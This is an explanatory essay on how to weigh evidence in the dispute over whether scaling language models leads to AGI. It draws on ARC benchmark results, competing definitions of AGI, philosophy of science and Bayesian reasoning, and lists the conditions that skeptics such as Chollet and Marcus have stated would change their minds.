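# What evidence would change a skeptic's mind about scaling toward AGI

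## What do "scaling", "AGI" and "generalisation" mean in this dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a possible AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, unlike a system that can only play chess or only recognise faces. The best-known AI systems of recent years are language models, which are programs that produce text. Companies have improved them largely by scaling them up, which means using more adjustable numbers inside the model, more text to learn from and more computing power. The scaling view is that scaling up present AI methods leads to AGI. A skeptic doubts at least one version of that claim, but may still think that language models are useful and that AGI is possible. Skeptics usually object that larger models handle more kinds of familiar problems without getting better at unfamiliar ones.

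In September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind one of Astra's most striking test results, credits the model with meaningful progress towards generalisation but declines to call it AGI. Some of this disagreement is about the model, but much of it is about what the terms mean.

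### How developers make and test a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function. Its input is text split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights; Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* mentions hundreds of billions of them. In a stage called pretraining, developers run the function over a huge collection of text and, after each batch, nudge the weights in the direction that would have given the actual next token a higher probability. The model's error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Once all training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, so a user who corrects the model changes only its input.

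After training a model to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to train it to complete tasks. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to a good score more probable. Nobody has to write out the solution, but the model must succeed occasionally or there is nothing to reinforce. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel staged a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer describes a model that gets one attempt in a hundred right, then ten, then ninety, and then moves on to longer tasks. The Skeptic answers that such training brings out abilities the model already has, and that no one had yet shown it adding new ones.

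Test-time computation is the computation a model uses while answering. Its weights stay fixed, but it can write out a long chain of reasoning, check it and start again before giving an answer. More test-time computation often helps, though not every increase does. When ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort under the same set-up, it scored 35.2% at "none", 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at "max".

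A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. To measure how well a model handles new cases, testers use a held-out test set, which contains only tasks the model did not see in training. The model is connected to the tasks by a harness, software that controls what the model sees, what it remembers from one step to the next and which tools it may use. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, playing a puzzle game. No leading model had got past the first level under the test's official harness. Sol solved all six levels under OpenAI's own harness, which kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI chose this game to illustrate the effect, so the typical effect may be smaller.

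### The scaling law

The scaling view has one precise ingredient. As developers raise the compute C, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training, and enlarge the model and its data in step, the loss L falls along a smooth curve known as a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is never completely predictable. Researchers estimate the constants A and α from smaller training runs, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks.

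In an illustrative case, α is 0.05 and a model has a loss of 2.70, of which 1.70 is irreducible. Ten times the compute multiplies the remaining 1.00 by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the total loss falls by 4%, to 2.59. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token rises from 6.7% to 7.5%. Halving the reducible part requires 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much.

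So each step is small and expensive, but the regularity of the steps impresses believers. The Believer in Patel's essay cites benchmark gains that had continued over eight orders of magnitude, and OpenAI's report that it could predict GPT-4's performance from training runs with up to 10,000 times less compute.

But loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have no bearing on whether a model can finish a proof. Suppose one token in a thousand determines whether a piece of reasoning succeeds, and a better model raises its probability for the right token there from 1% to 90%. Its abilities have changed a great deal, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0045, which would be hard to notice within the 0.11 in the example above. That 0.11 could just as well come from slightly better guesses at punctuation and place names. The curve can therefore be used to predict the average loss,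 but not which tasks will become solvable at the next size up. Patel's Skeptic adds that models already beat people at predicting the next token, which is not an ability anyone wanted for its own sake.

### Three versions of the scaling view

The narrow version holds that training larger models on more data to predict text is enough to reach AGI. The Believer argues that good prediction requires understanding. To continue a passage of *The Selfish Gene*, for example, a model has to understand the gene-centred view of evolution. Many enthusiasts had already moved beyond this version by June 2024, when Patel told the AI researcher François Chollet, in the interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that a lot of the strongest believers in scale thought reinforcement learning or test-time computation was also needed. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief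 AI scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both reject the idea that scale is enough. Transformer quotes LeCun as saying that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). It also quotes Sutskever, who regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that has given way to a new age of research. Sutskever's doubt carries some extra weight, since Patel had listed him in 2023 among the people who foresaw the gains from scaling.

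The broad version is that scaling will be enough for AGI if it also covers the rest of the present recipe: reinforcement learning, test-time computation and tools. The online essay *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* attributes something close to this view to the large AI laboratories and to Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the *Situational Awareness* series. It lists Chollet, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as doubters, with a warning that it is generalising loosely about all of them. In 2023, Patel estimated a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together would produce AGI by 2040.

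Chollet's position shows why it helps to keep these versions separate. In the 2024 interview he objected to the word "add" because he saw the ability to adapt while solving a problem as the whole problem, not a finishing touch on a big pretrained model. By August 2025, according to eWeek's *AI Skeptic Slashes AGI Timeline to 5 Years*, he thought that models had begun to adapt at test time, and he had cut his estimate for AGI from ten years to five. He did not credit bigger models for the change, so he could keep his doubts about the narrow version while greatly revising his view of the newer systems.

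Someone who holds the indirect version can accept that scaled systems will not themselves be AGI and still expect them to find the missing ideas. A commenter on *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* thinks scalers really mean that models need only become good enough to start fixing their own flaws and helping with the next round of scaling. Another commenter replies that this requires an advanced researcher, not a coding assistant. If most of a project's time goes on thinking up ideas and waiting for training runs, writing the code ten times faster speeds up the whole project by perhaps 50%. The indirect version is the hardest to test with puzzles, because a model might fail them and still be useful in a laboratory.

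Skeptics also differ in how much they deny. The essay illustrates this with sorting. Insertion sort, which puts items into their places one at a time, can sort a list of any length, so a critic who says it can't sort a million items is wrong. But the number of steps grows with the square of the length, so a million items take on the order of a trillion steps, compared with about twenty million for a good algorithm. Similarly, a skeptic may claim that language models only memorise or, more plausibly, that they memorise too much and learn too little on the spot, which makes generality possible in principle but impractical. No single solved task refutes this weaker claim, which is better tested by measuring the resources that models need.

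### Generalisation, skill and intelligence

Generalisation is success on cases that differ from those in a system's training, and it comes in degrees. A Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, illustrates the lower degrees. A model that can decode only messages it has already seen does not generalise at all. If it decodes new messages with a shift of three, the most common shift in online examples, it applies a familiar method to new content. If it can also decode a shift of nine, it has probably learned the general rule. (Chollet said in 2024 that models could handle shifts of three or five but failed at nine.) A higher degree is solving tasks that need known methods in an unfamiliar combination. The highest is solving novel tasks, whose solution method is neither in the training data nor a slight alteration of one that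 is.

A particular success is often hard to place on this scale. Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar and a dictionary of a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model could then translate the language. The result is consistent with two explanations. Patel saw it as efficient learning of something new. Chollet assumed the model was reusing a template for such work that it had picked up from its vast training data.

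Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. Skill is how well a system does a given task. Intelligence is the ability to quickly master a task one has not prepared for, from very little data, and he has also given it a formal measure. On his account, a system can have almost any amount of skill and no intelligence if someone has stored enough solutions in it. In one problem he discussed from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, a class has 30 students. One-fifth are aged 12, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, and the solver must find how many are none of these ages. The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. A solver can get there by recognising the type of problem and filling in the numbers, which Chollet is willing to call reasoning in a weak sense. Reasoning in the strong sense means assembling a new procedure out of known parts, without a stored template. To test for this he created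 ARC, a collection of small grid puzzles. Each gives a few worked examples of an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid.

He cares about the difference because the world changes. If we only ever faced a fixed set of situations, evolution could have encoded the right response to each in our genes, much as he thinks it did for many insects. He accepts that stored skill may automate a great many jobs, as long as the work doesn't change.

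Patel replied that skill and intelligence lie on one spectrum. People also learn by drilling, he argued, since a child needs years of exercises before calculus, and nobody says the child has merely memorised it. He also brought up grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later, with continued training, learns the general rule behind them. A model has limited capacity, and one program that serves many skills takes up less of it than a separate program for each, so larger models might progress from single skills towards general ones in this way. Chollet conceded much of this, agreeing that the need to compress pushes models to reuse pieces of what they have learned and that they generalise to some degree. When Patel said that language models were covering the earliest part of the spectrum, Chollet answered, "I think so."

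The disagreement is narrower than slogans about memorisation suggest. Patel believed that GPT-4 generalised further than GPT-2. Chollet maintained that GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors but generalised no further.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would rather stop talking about intelligence. They point out that models which score higher on ARC do not always rank higher with users or on practical tasks. In place of intelligence they propose generality, the expected score of a model M over a whole environment of tasks:

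E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q gives the probability of each task appearing. They would also look at how performance falls as tasks get harder. This approach is attractive because a tester can measure breadth and reliability, but the result depends on Q. If Q contains only familiar tasks, a large enough store of templates will do as well as any other system. If it contains novel ones, the disagreement between Chollet and Patel remains, only in different terms.

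### Three definitions of AGI and one system

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper from Google, quotes an early definition that also included learning to solve problems the system "didn't know about" when it was built.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

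The third definition is based on range of abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten broad abilities drawn from a long-established theory of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and weight them equally. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. Both score zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has recently learned. They note that the definition concerns human-level AI and does not directly forecast automation.

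Astra fares differently under each of them.

| Definition of AGI | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human | 99.9% or 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Met for one kind of game, under one harness; unproven for "any skill" |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on a test of computer use, 59.3% on office tasks, 41.4% on multi-step workflows | Not shown |
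| Matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities | No published score; GPT-5 had 57% | Open, and negative if it cannot store new memories |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Under the more generous harness, which kept the model's reasoning between moves, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This is direct evidence of efficient learning. ARC Prize urges caution partly because the games are closed and rule-bound. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said the test covers one specific part of general intelligence.

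The work scores come from OpenAI and are percentages on test tasks, so they do not directly compare Astra with people in jobs. Live Science reports that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor when Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney also objects to the definition itself. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and it is not obvious why any of that should set the threshold for intelligence.

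For the educated-adult definition, the project's website lists scores from Hendrycks and colleagues only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the research firm Forrester calls Astra an early form of "competent" AGI but acknowledges that the learning it observed was confined to a single session. If nothing carries over between sessions, Astra's storage score would be at or near zero. Storage is one of ten equally weighted parts, so Astra's total could not be much above 90%.

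Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that such definitions measure different quantities and that more evidence about capabilities cannot reconcile them. He examined the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outdid an educated adult at many tasks, and found that only a definition based on performance on selected tasks supported it. Definitions based on skill acquisition did not, since the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition had solved 24% of the private puzzles. He did all the scoring himself and says that others need to repeat it. Efficient learning of unfamiliar puzzles was a clear failure in his survey, but with Astra it is now where the case for AGI looks strongest.

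A verdict can also change within a single definition, depending on how the scores are combined. An ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for a missing one. *Coherence based measure of AGI* calculates a plain average of 58% from the same ten scores for GPT-5, but about 24% when it penalises unevenness. A geometric mean would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it multiplies the ten scores together before taking the root, and GPT-5's score for memory storage is zero.

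## When does an observation count for or against a claim about generalisation?

Two people who agree on what generalisation means can still draw opposite conclusions from the same result. A result favours one account only if it is more probable under that account than under its rival. Gemini 1.5's translations of a rare language could not settle the disagreement between Patel and Chollet, because good translations were likely under both of their accounts. People on both sides of the scaling dispute can make this standard hard to apply by stating their views so loosely that no result would be surprising, or by blaming an unwelcome result on the test.

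### Claims that rule something out

In *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, Karl Popper (1962) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had never seen the child, but he easily explained the case with his theory of inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold. Popper had realised that the theory would fit any behaviour. By its account, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child are both driven by feelings of inferiority, the first to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue.

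Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the Sun bends passing starlight, so stars that appear close to the Sun during an eclipse should look slightly out of place. Eddington's expedition observed this shift in 1919. If the shift had clearly been absent, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain events, and observing one of them falsifies the theory. He also concluded that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that people would not have expected to come true without the theory.

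"It is only interpolation", meaning that a model only fills the gaps between known examples, can be made to fit any result, like Adler's theory. A large model's training data is so vast that a critic can nearly always suppose it contains something close enough to explain a success, and a failure needs no explanation. "The next model will do it" is just as flexible, since every success confirms it and every failure only postpones the date. No number of failures can contradict the claim that some larger model will succeed, because a still larger model is always possible. "No language model can do this" is testable because a single success would refute it. A skeptic who retreats from "cannot" to "only interpolation" after a success has replaced a testable claim with one that may fit any result.

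Either side can make its claim testable by stating limits beforehand. A skeptic could predict that no model will solve more than half of a set of puzzles written after the model's training ended. A scaling advocate could name a task, a pass mark, an amount of compute and a deadline. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of generality means nothing until someone specifies the family of tasks, how often each occurs, how performance is measured and what resources are allowed. He thinks the lack of a shared definition of AGI prevents falsifiable claims and encourages people to change the criteria after seeing results.

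In June 2024, Chollet named a condition for changing his mind. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND advise policymakers to set explicit triggers for reassessment. Their examples include an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind longer timelines, though people would probably disagree about what "substantially" means in the second.

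### Blaming the test

A claim about a system rarely predicts a score without auxiliary assumptions, such as that the system had not seen the test items before. Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, described the same problem in physics. Newton thought that light consisted of tiny projectiles. Together with assumptions about the forces that act on them, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem argued that this result showed that either the projectile hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions was false, but not which. He believed that physicists could have built a projectile theory that fit Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the effort.

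The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. He held that we can keep any statement, whatever we observe, if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere, even in the laws of logic. Gillies distinguishes Duhem's thesis from Quine's and suggests using the name "Duhem-Quine thesis" for one that combines elements of both. Duhem's more modest version is enough for AI tests, and it does not make every excuse equally good. Duhem wrote that a physicist who blames one hypothesis is justified only to the extent that he is confident in all the others.

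Suppose someone predicts that a model that generalises will pass a certain puzzle test. The prediction assumes that the puzzles were new to the model, that the harness gave it the information it needed and that the scoring accepted every correct answer. A scaling advocate can therefore blame a failure on the harness, and a skeptic can attribute a pass to puzzles leaking into the training data, without either making a logical mistake.

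A further assumption is that the score measures the ability in question. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats most such abilities as theoretical properties, which no benchmark can capture straightforwardly, so inferring the ability from the score needs its own justification. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) warns that people understand "reasoning" as if it described a person, and then assume that the model has related abilities too.

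Sometimes the doubtful assumption is a whole theory. Some linguists judge language models by how well they conform to minimalist syntax, a theory of grammar. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) replies that if a model uses language well enough to pass for a person in conversation and still doesn't conform, "so much the worse for minimalist syntax". He has some independent support for this, because children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgements about it, so failing at such judgements is weak evidence of incompetence.

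Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the patient apart, rather than a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel separately. AI testers are often closer to the watchmaker, because they can check some assumptions separately. When OpenAI changed the harness around GPT-5.6 Sol, the model got further, so the official harness was at least part of the reason for the earlier failures. Other assumptions are much harder to check. Outsiders, for example, can't remove a suspicious puzzle from a model's training data and retrain it.

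### Revisions that predict and revisions that protect

If people can always blame an auxiliary assumption, we need some way to tell when they should. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper had underestimated how stubborn good scientists are. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) points out that when Newton published his theory, it could not fully explain the Moon's motion, and nobody gave it up for that reason. Lakatos describes a body of research as having a hard core, which its supporters refuse to abandon, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust. When a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian may propose that an unknown planet is pulling on it. This protects Newton's laws, but it also gives astronomers a place to look for the unknown planet.

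Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls a revision to a theory theoretically progressive if the new theory predicts some novel fact that the old one did not, and empirically progressive if observation confirms some of those predictions. A series of revisions that fails either test is degenerating. His favourite example of degeneration was Marxism, whose supporters explained the revolution in backward Russia and the later uprisings in socialist countries only after they had happened. His examples of progress include the return of a comet, which Halley calculated 72 years ahead.

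The hard core of the scaling view is that enlarging present methods leads to AGI. Many of its supporters moved from the narrow version to the broad one, which adds other ingredients. This move protects the core, because the failures of purely pretrained models no longer count against it. The move is also progressive if supporters predict which abilities the additions will bring and those abilities then appear. The programme is degenerating if they add another ingredient after every failure and never say what would show that the broad version is insufficient.

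Skeptics also need to make predictions that can be tested. After an unexpected success, a skeptic may propose that the model recombines stored patterns while answering. That idea could be useful because it suggests that performance should fall as a task requires longer combinations, and fall furthest when the pieces themselves are unfamiliar. Testers can check this. But if the skeptic uses "recombination" to mean whatever the model just did, they have protected their old view without making a prediction.

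Lakatos wanted critics to treat young research programmes leniently, since they can take decades to produce results. He thought people could honestly stick with a degenerating programme as long as its record stays public. This is sensible advice for a historian but less useful to someone deciding this year whether to believe a laboratory's forecast. He also held that nothing refutes a theory until a better one exists. By that standard, skeptics can't refute the scaling view with a list of failures; they need an account that also predicts where the models succeed.

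### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that data are not evidence for a claim if the method was practically certain to agree with it and had little or no chance of exposing its flaws. One of her examples is a model that Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins developed to predict which chemotherapy would help each cancer patient. Over 100 patients signed up for personalised treatment in clinical trials at Duke University. A student reported that Potti and Nevins had removed more than half of the original samples, keeping only those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data apart, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

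In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), Mayo adds that a claim gains support when it passes a test that would probably have revealed its flaws. She also stresses that a test is severe only in relation to a particular claim. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance from much smaller training runs was a severe test of the claim that performance follows a predictable curve. It hardly tested whether GPT-4 could handle novel tasks, since the curve might have held either way. Similarly, a high score after targeted training can be good evidence that a system learns a type of puzzle with practice, but poor evidence that it would solve such puzzles without practice.

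Skeptics can break the rule as easily as companies can if they are careless. A model that answers correctly 99% of the time will make about ten mistakes in 1,000 attempts. Someone who searches for mistakes and publishes the three silliest can almost always find them, even when the model is very reliable.

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, applies a related standard to benchmarks. A benchmark fails his test if a system without the claimed ability can pass it, or if the benchmark can't single out a system that has the ability. He cares about mechanisms, so even human-level learning speed would not satisfy him if a system could reach it by brute force. A skeptic could use this standard to dismiss any score. Kalaitzidis limits that danger by saying people should reject his approach if standard benchmarks predict performance in really novel conditions at least as well as his criteria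 do.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayesian reasoning puts numbers on these ideas. The numbers here are invented for illustration and don't describe any actual model. Suppose that a system either adapts to novel tasks (A) or only covers the test with stored patterns (S), and that before any testing we give A a probability of 20%. The odds of A against S are then 1 to 4. After an observation E, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

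P(A | E) / P(S | E) = [P(A) / P(S)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | S)]

The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio or Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the observation is under A than under S (Mayo, 2025). Each row of the table starts again from 20%.

| Observation | Probability under A | Probability under S | Likelihood ratio | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score after targeted training | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
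| High score on unseen tasks without such training | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 75% |
| Low score on the same unseen tasks | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 10% |

We would expect an adaptable system to score high after targeted training, but a system with only stored patterns quite often does too, so a high score barely changes the odds that a system is adaptable. A high score on unseen tasks is stronger evidence because a system with only stored patterns rarely gets one. It multiplies the odds by 12, from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. A low score on unseen tasks changes the odds less because even an adaptable system fails this hard test four times in ten.

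The second test can move the probability up or down, but we can't know beforehand which way it will go. The overall chance of a high score is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.16, which leaves 0.84 for a low one. The average of the two possible conclusions, weighted by how probable each is, equals the starting point:

0.16 × 0.75 + 0.84 × 0.095 ≈ 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that if we expect a test to leave us more confident on average, we should be more confident already. His example of the error is witch trials, where fleeing proved a woman's guilt, but if she stayed, the devil had prevented her from leaving. A skeptic makes a similar mistake by treating a low score as proof that models can't generalise while planning to dismiss a high score as interpolation. So does a scaling advocate who counts a pass as evidence but would have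 dismissed a failure.

We can use the same arithmetic to calculate how much a doubtful auxiliary assumption weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the supposedly unseen tasks had leaked, and that either kind of system would get a high score with probability 0.9 if they had. The chance of a high score is now 0.66 under A and 0.22 under S. The likelihood ratio drops from 12 to 3, and the new probability of A drops from 75% to 43%. A skeptic who raises a possible leak is therefore right that it weakens the evidence, but would have to be nearly certain of the leak to dismiss the score entirely.

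People who start with different priors can agree on all of this and still disagree. With the original ratio of 12, someone who began at 50% moves to 92%, and someone who began at 2% moves to 20%. The second person can reasonably remain doubtful, but should be less doubtful than before.

Mayo objects to relying on likelihood ratios because they ignore how researchers obtained the data. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a system that has only stored patterns, each with an independent 5% chance of a high score. The chance of at least one high score is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the company announces only the winner, a reader who doesn't know about the other attempts will arrive at 75% on very weak grounds. The reader can correct this by using the probability of such an announcement, but only if the company discloses how many versions it tried. The announcement was almost certain under A and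 64% probable under S, which gives a ratio of about 1.6 and a probability of only 28%.

### What one success or one failure can show

Mayo also objects to the choice of rival hypotheses. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers had argued that one white swan can provide a stringent test of "90% of swans are white" if the alternative is "all swans are black". She replies that the bird refutes the alternative but is hardly good evidence that 90% of swans are white. The two hypotheses leave out every proportion in between. If 30% of swans are white, a randomly chosen swan will be white fairly often, and seeing a white one favours the 90% hypothesis over the 30% hypothesis by a factor of only three.

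If a skeptic says that language models cannot solve novel tasks, one clear success refutes the claim, provided that the task really was novel. It doesn't establish that models can generally solve such tasks, because a model that solves only one in ten will also produce successes. Establishing a general ability takes many tasks, chosen at random from those the claim covers. A system with a true success rate of 90% has slightly less than a 5% chance of solving 29 in a row, so 29 straight successes would be fairly strong evidence that the rate is higher than 90%, at least for the collection the tasks were drawn from. Majumdar argues that even an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's claim to generality. His result shows that this can happen, but not how often.

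A single failure shows that a particular system failed under particular conditions. It is weak evidence about larger systems unless someone had predicted that this one would succeed. Suppose we give the scaling view a 50% chance of being true. A scaling advocate gave the present model a 10% chance of passing a test, and a skeptic gave it 5%. If the model fails, the probability of the scaling view falls only to about 49%. Had the advocate given the model a 90% chance, the same failure would have cut that probability to about 10%. People who never make confident forecasts can therefore hold on to their view through many failures.

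### Moved goalposts and corrected tests

Nobody should have to stand by a broken test merely because they once endorsed it. But anyone who dislikes a result has a motive to discover that the test was broken. A few checks help to separate a justified correction from a moved goalpost:

- The critic should be able to describe the defect without mentioning who passed. An answer key with mistakes in it is defective whoever scores well.
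- The objection should apply in both directions. If a critic would have accepted the test after the opposite result, the objection is worth much less.
- The claim should stay the same. Swapping flawed puzzles for better ones corrects the test. Swapping puzzles for paid work changes the subject, which is fine if the critic first admits that the prediction about puzzles failed.
- The revised claim should forbid something new, as Lakatos required, and the critic should say what before the next result arrives.
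- The old prediction should stay on the record. If the defect explains only part of the result, the rest should still change the critic's mind to some extent.

Suppose a skeptic predicts that no model will solve more than half of 100 new puzzles, and a model solves 80. The skeptic then discovers that 20 of the puzzles were online before the model's training. This is a real defect in the test, but the prediction still fails, because even if the model had memorised all 20, it solved 60 of the other 80, or 75%. If 60 puzzles had been online, the model might have solved as few as 20 of the remaining 40, and the prediction could still hold. Since the same complaint can fail or succeed, it matters whether the skeptic recounts without the leaked puzzles and accepts the result.

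A scaling advocate might complain that a model failed because its harness discarded its earlier reasoning. This objection is good if human players could remember their own moves, and better if the advocate predicts that restoring the memory will also help in games nobody has tried yet. If the advocate instead tries one harness after another until the score looks impressive, they should report how many they tried. A series of harder tests, such as the three versions of ARC, moves the goalposts if a system can pass each test in turn without changing what the test's supporters believe, but not simply because the tests get harder.

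## What have skeptics said would change their minds?

Few skeptics of the scaling view have said precisely, before the results came in, what would change their minds. Chollet did so when asked directly on a podcast, and Gary Marcus did so by betting on a list of ten tasks. Others made predictions that only implied what would change their minds, or described a test and then said they wouldn't trust it.

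### Chollet's condition

In June 2024, Patel asked Chollet what GPT-5 would have to do to convince him it was on the path to AGI. Chollet said he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model is given a task that is truly novel relative to its training data and adapts to it on the fly. He would apply the same standard to any AI technique, and he wanted the system to pick up new skills efficiently.

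Chollet's condition concerns the path to AGI, so a system could meet it years before AGI arrives. The condition is also imprecise, because Chollet gave no number for a critical mass and no unit for efficiency. Outsiders also can't tell whether a task is novel to a model without knowing its training data.

Patel asked Chollet whether a score of 80% on the ARC puzzles by the biggest model within a year would mean that language models were on track for AGI. Chollet doubted that would happen and said he would have to look at how the model had done it. If its developers had trained it on millions or billions of similar puzzles, the model would still be relying on memory. When Patel asked again, Chollet said that 80% would "quite possibly" mean models were on track, as long as the developers hadn't tried to anticipate the test in training. He said average people, recruited through an online job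 marketplace, score about 85%, and smart people score 90% to 95%.

The proviso about training is reasonable, but if nobody can inspect the training, a skeptic can use the proviso to dismiss almost any result. It is also awkward to apply to an entry like Jack Cole's, which had reached 35% by 2024 with a small model of 240 million parameters. Cole trained the model on millions of generated ARC tasks, which Chollet's proviso excludes, but the system also did some of the adapting Chollet had asked for, by adjusting a copy of its weights to each test puzzle while solving it. Chollet said the score fell to 1% or 2% without that step. He thought the adapting worked extremely well and took it as a sign of what ordinary language models lacked.

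In the same conversation, Chollet also made a riskier claim, that models struggled with ARC because its tasks were unfamiliar. Patel had suggested that they struggled because they received the grids as strings of numbers, and that models trained on images would soon do better. Chollet replied that a language model trained on some of the tasks had no trouble with small variations of them, so it could evidently read the grids. A jump in scores as soon as models learned to handle images, without any new ability to adapt, would have counted against his explanation.

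Chollet made another commitment in spring 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he told Fast Company that any rapid improvement on the test would represent real progress towards AGI. This condition is easier to meet than his 2024 one, but meeting it would commit him to a weaker conclusion, because a system can make real progress towards AGI and still be far from it.

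### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, offered to bet Musk that his expectations for AI were wrong. On 30 December 2024, Marcus published a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and was optimistic about AI progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list the ten tasks below. They describe four as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The last column, which isn't part of the bet, is a rough assessment of whether a system could pass with methods it already knows, without adapting to anything novel.

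| | Task | Human level | Could known methods be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and explain the characters' motives | Ordinary adult | Probably |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Probably |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times length and quality, without obvious made-up facts | Ordinary adult | Yes, with good fact-checking |
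| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | No, if the games are really new |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Yes, with a case database |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert, and not by gluing libraries together | Expert | For ordinary programs |
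| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction with little or no human help | Top of the field | Unclear |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Top of the field | Unclear |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Top of the field | Unlikely |
| 10 | Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | Top of the field | For many proofs |

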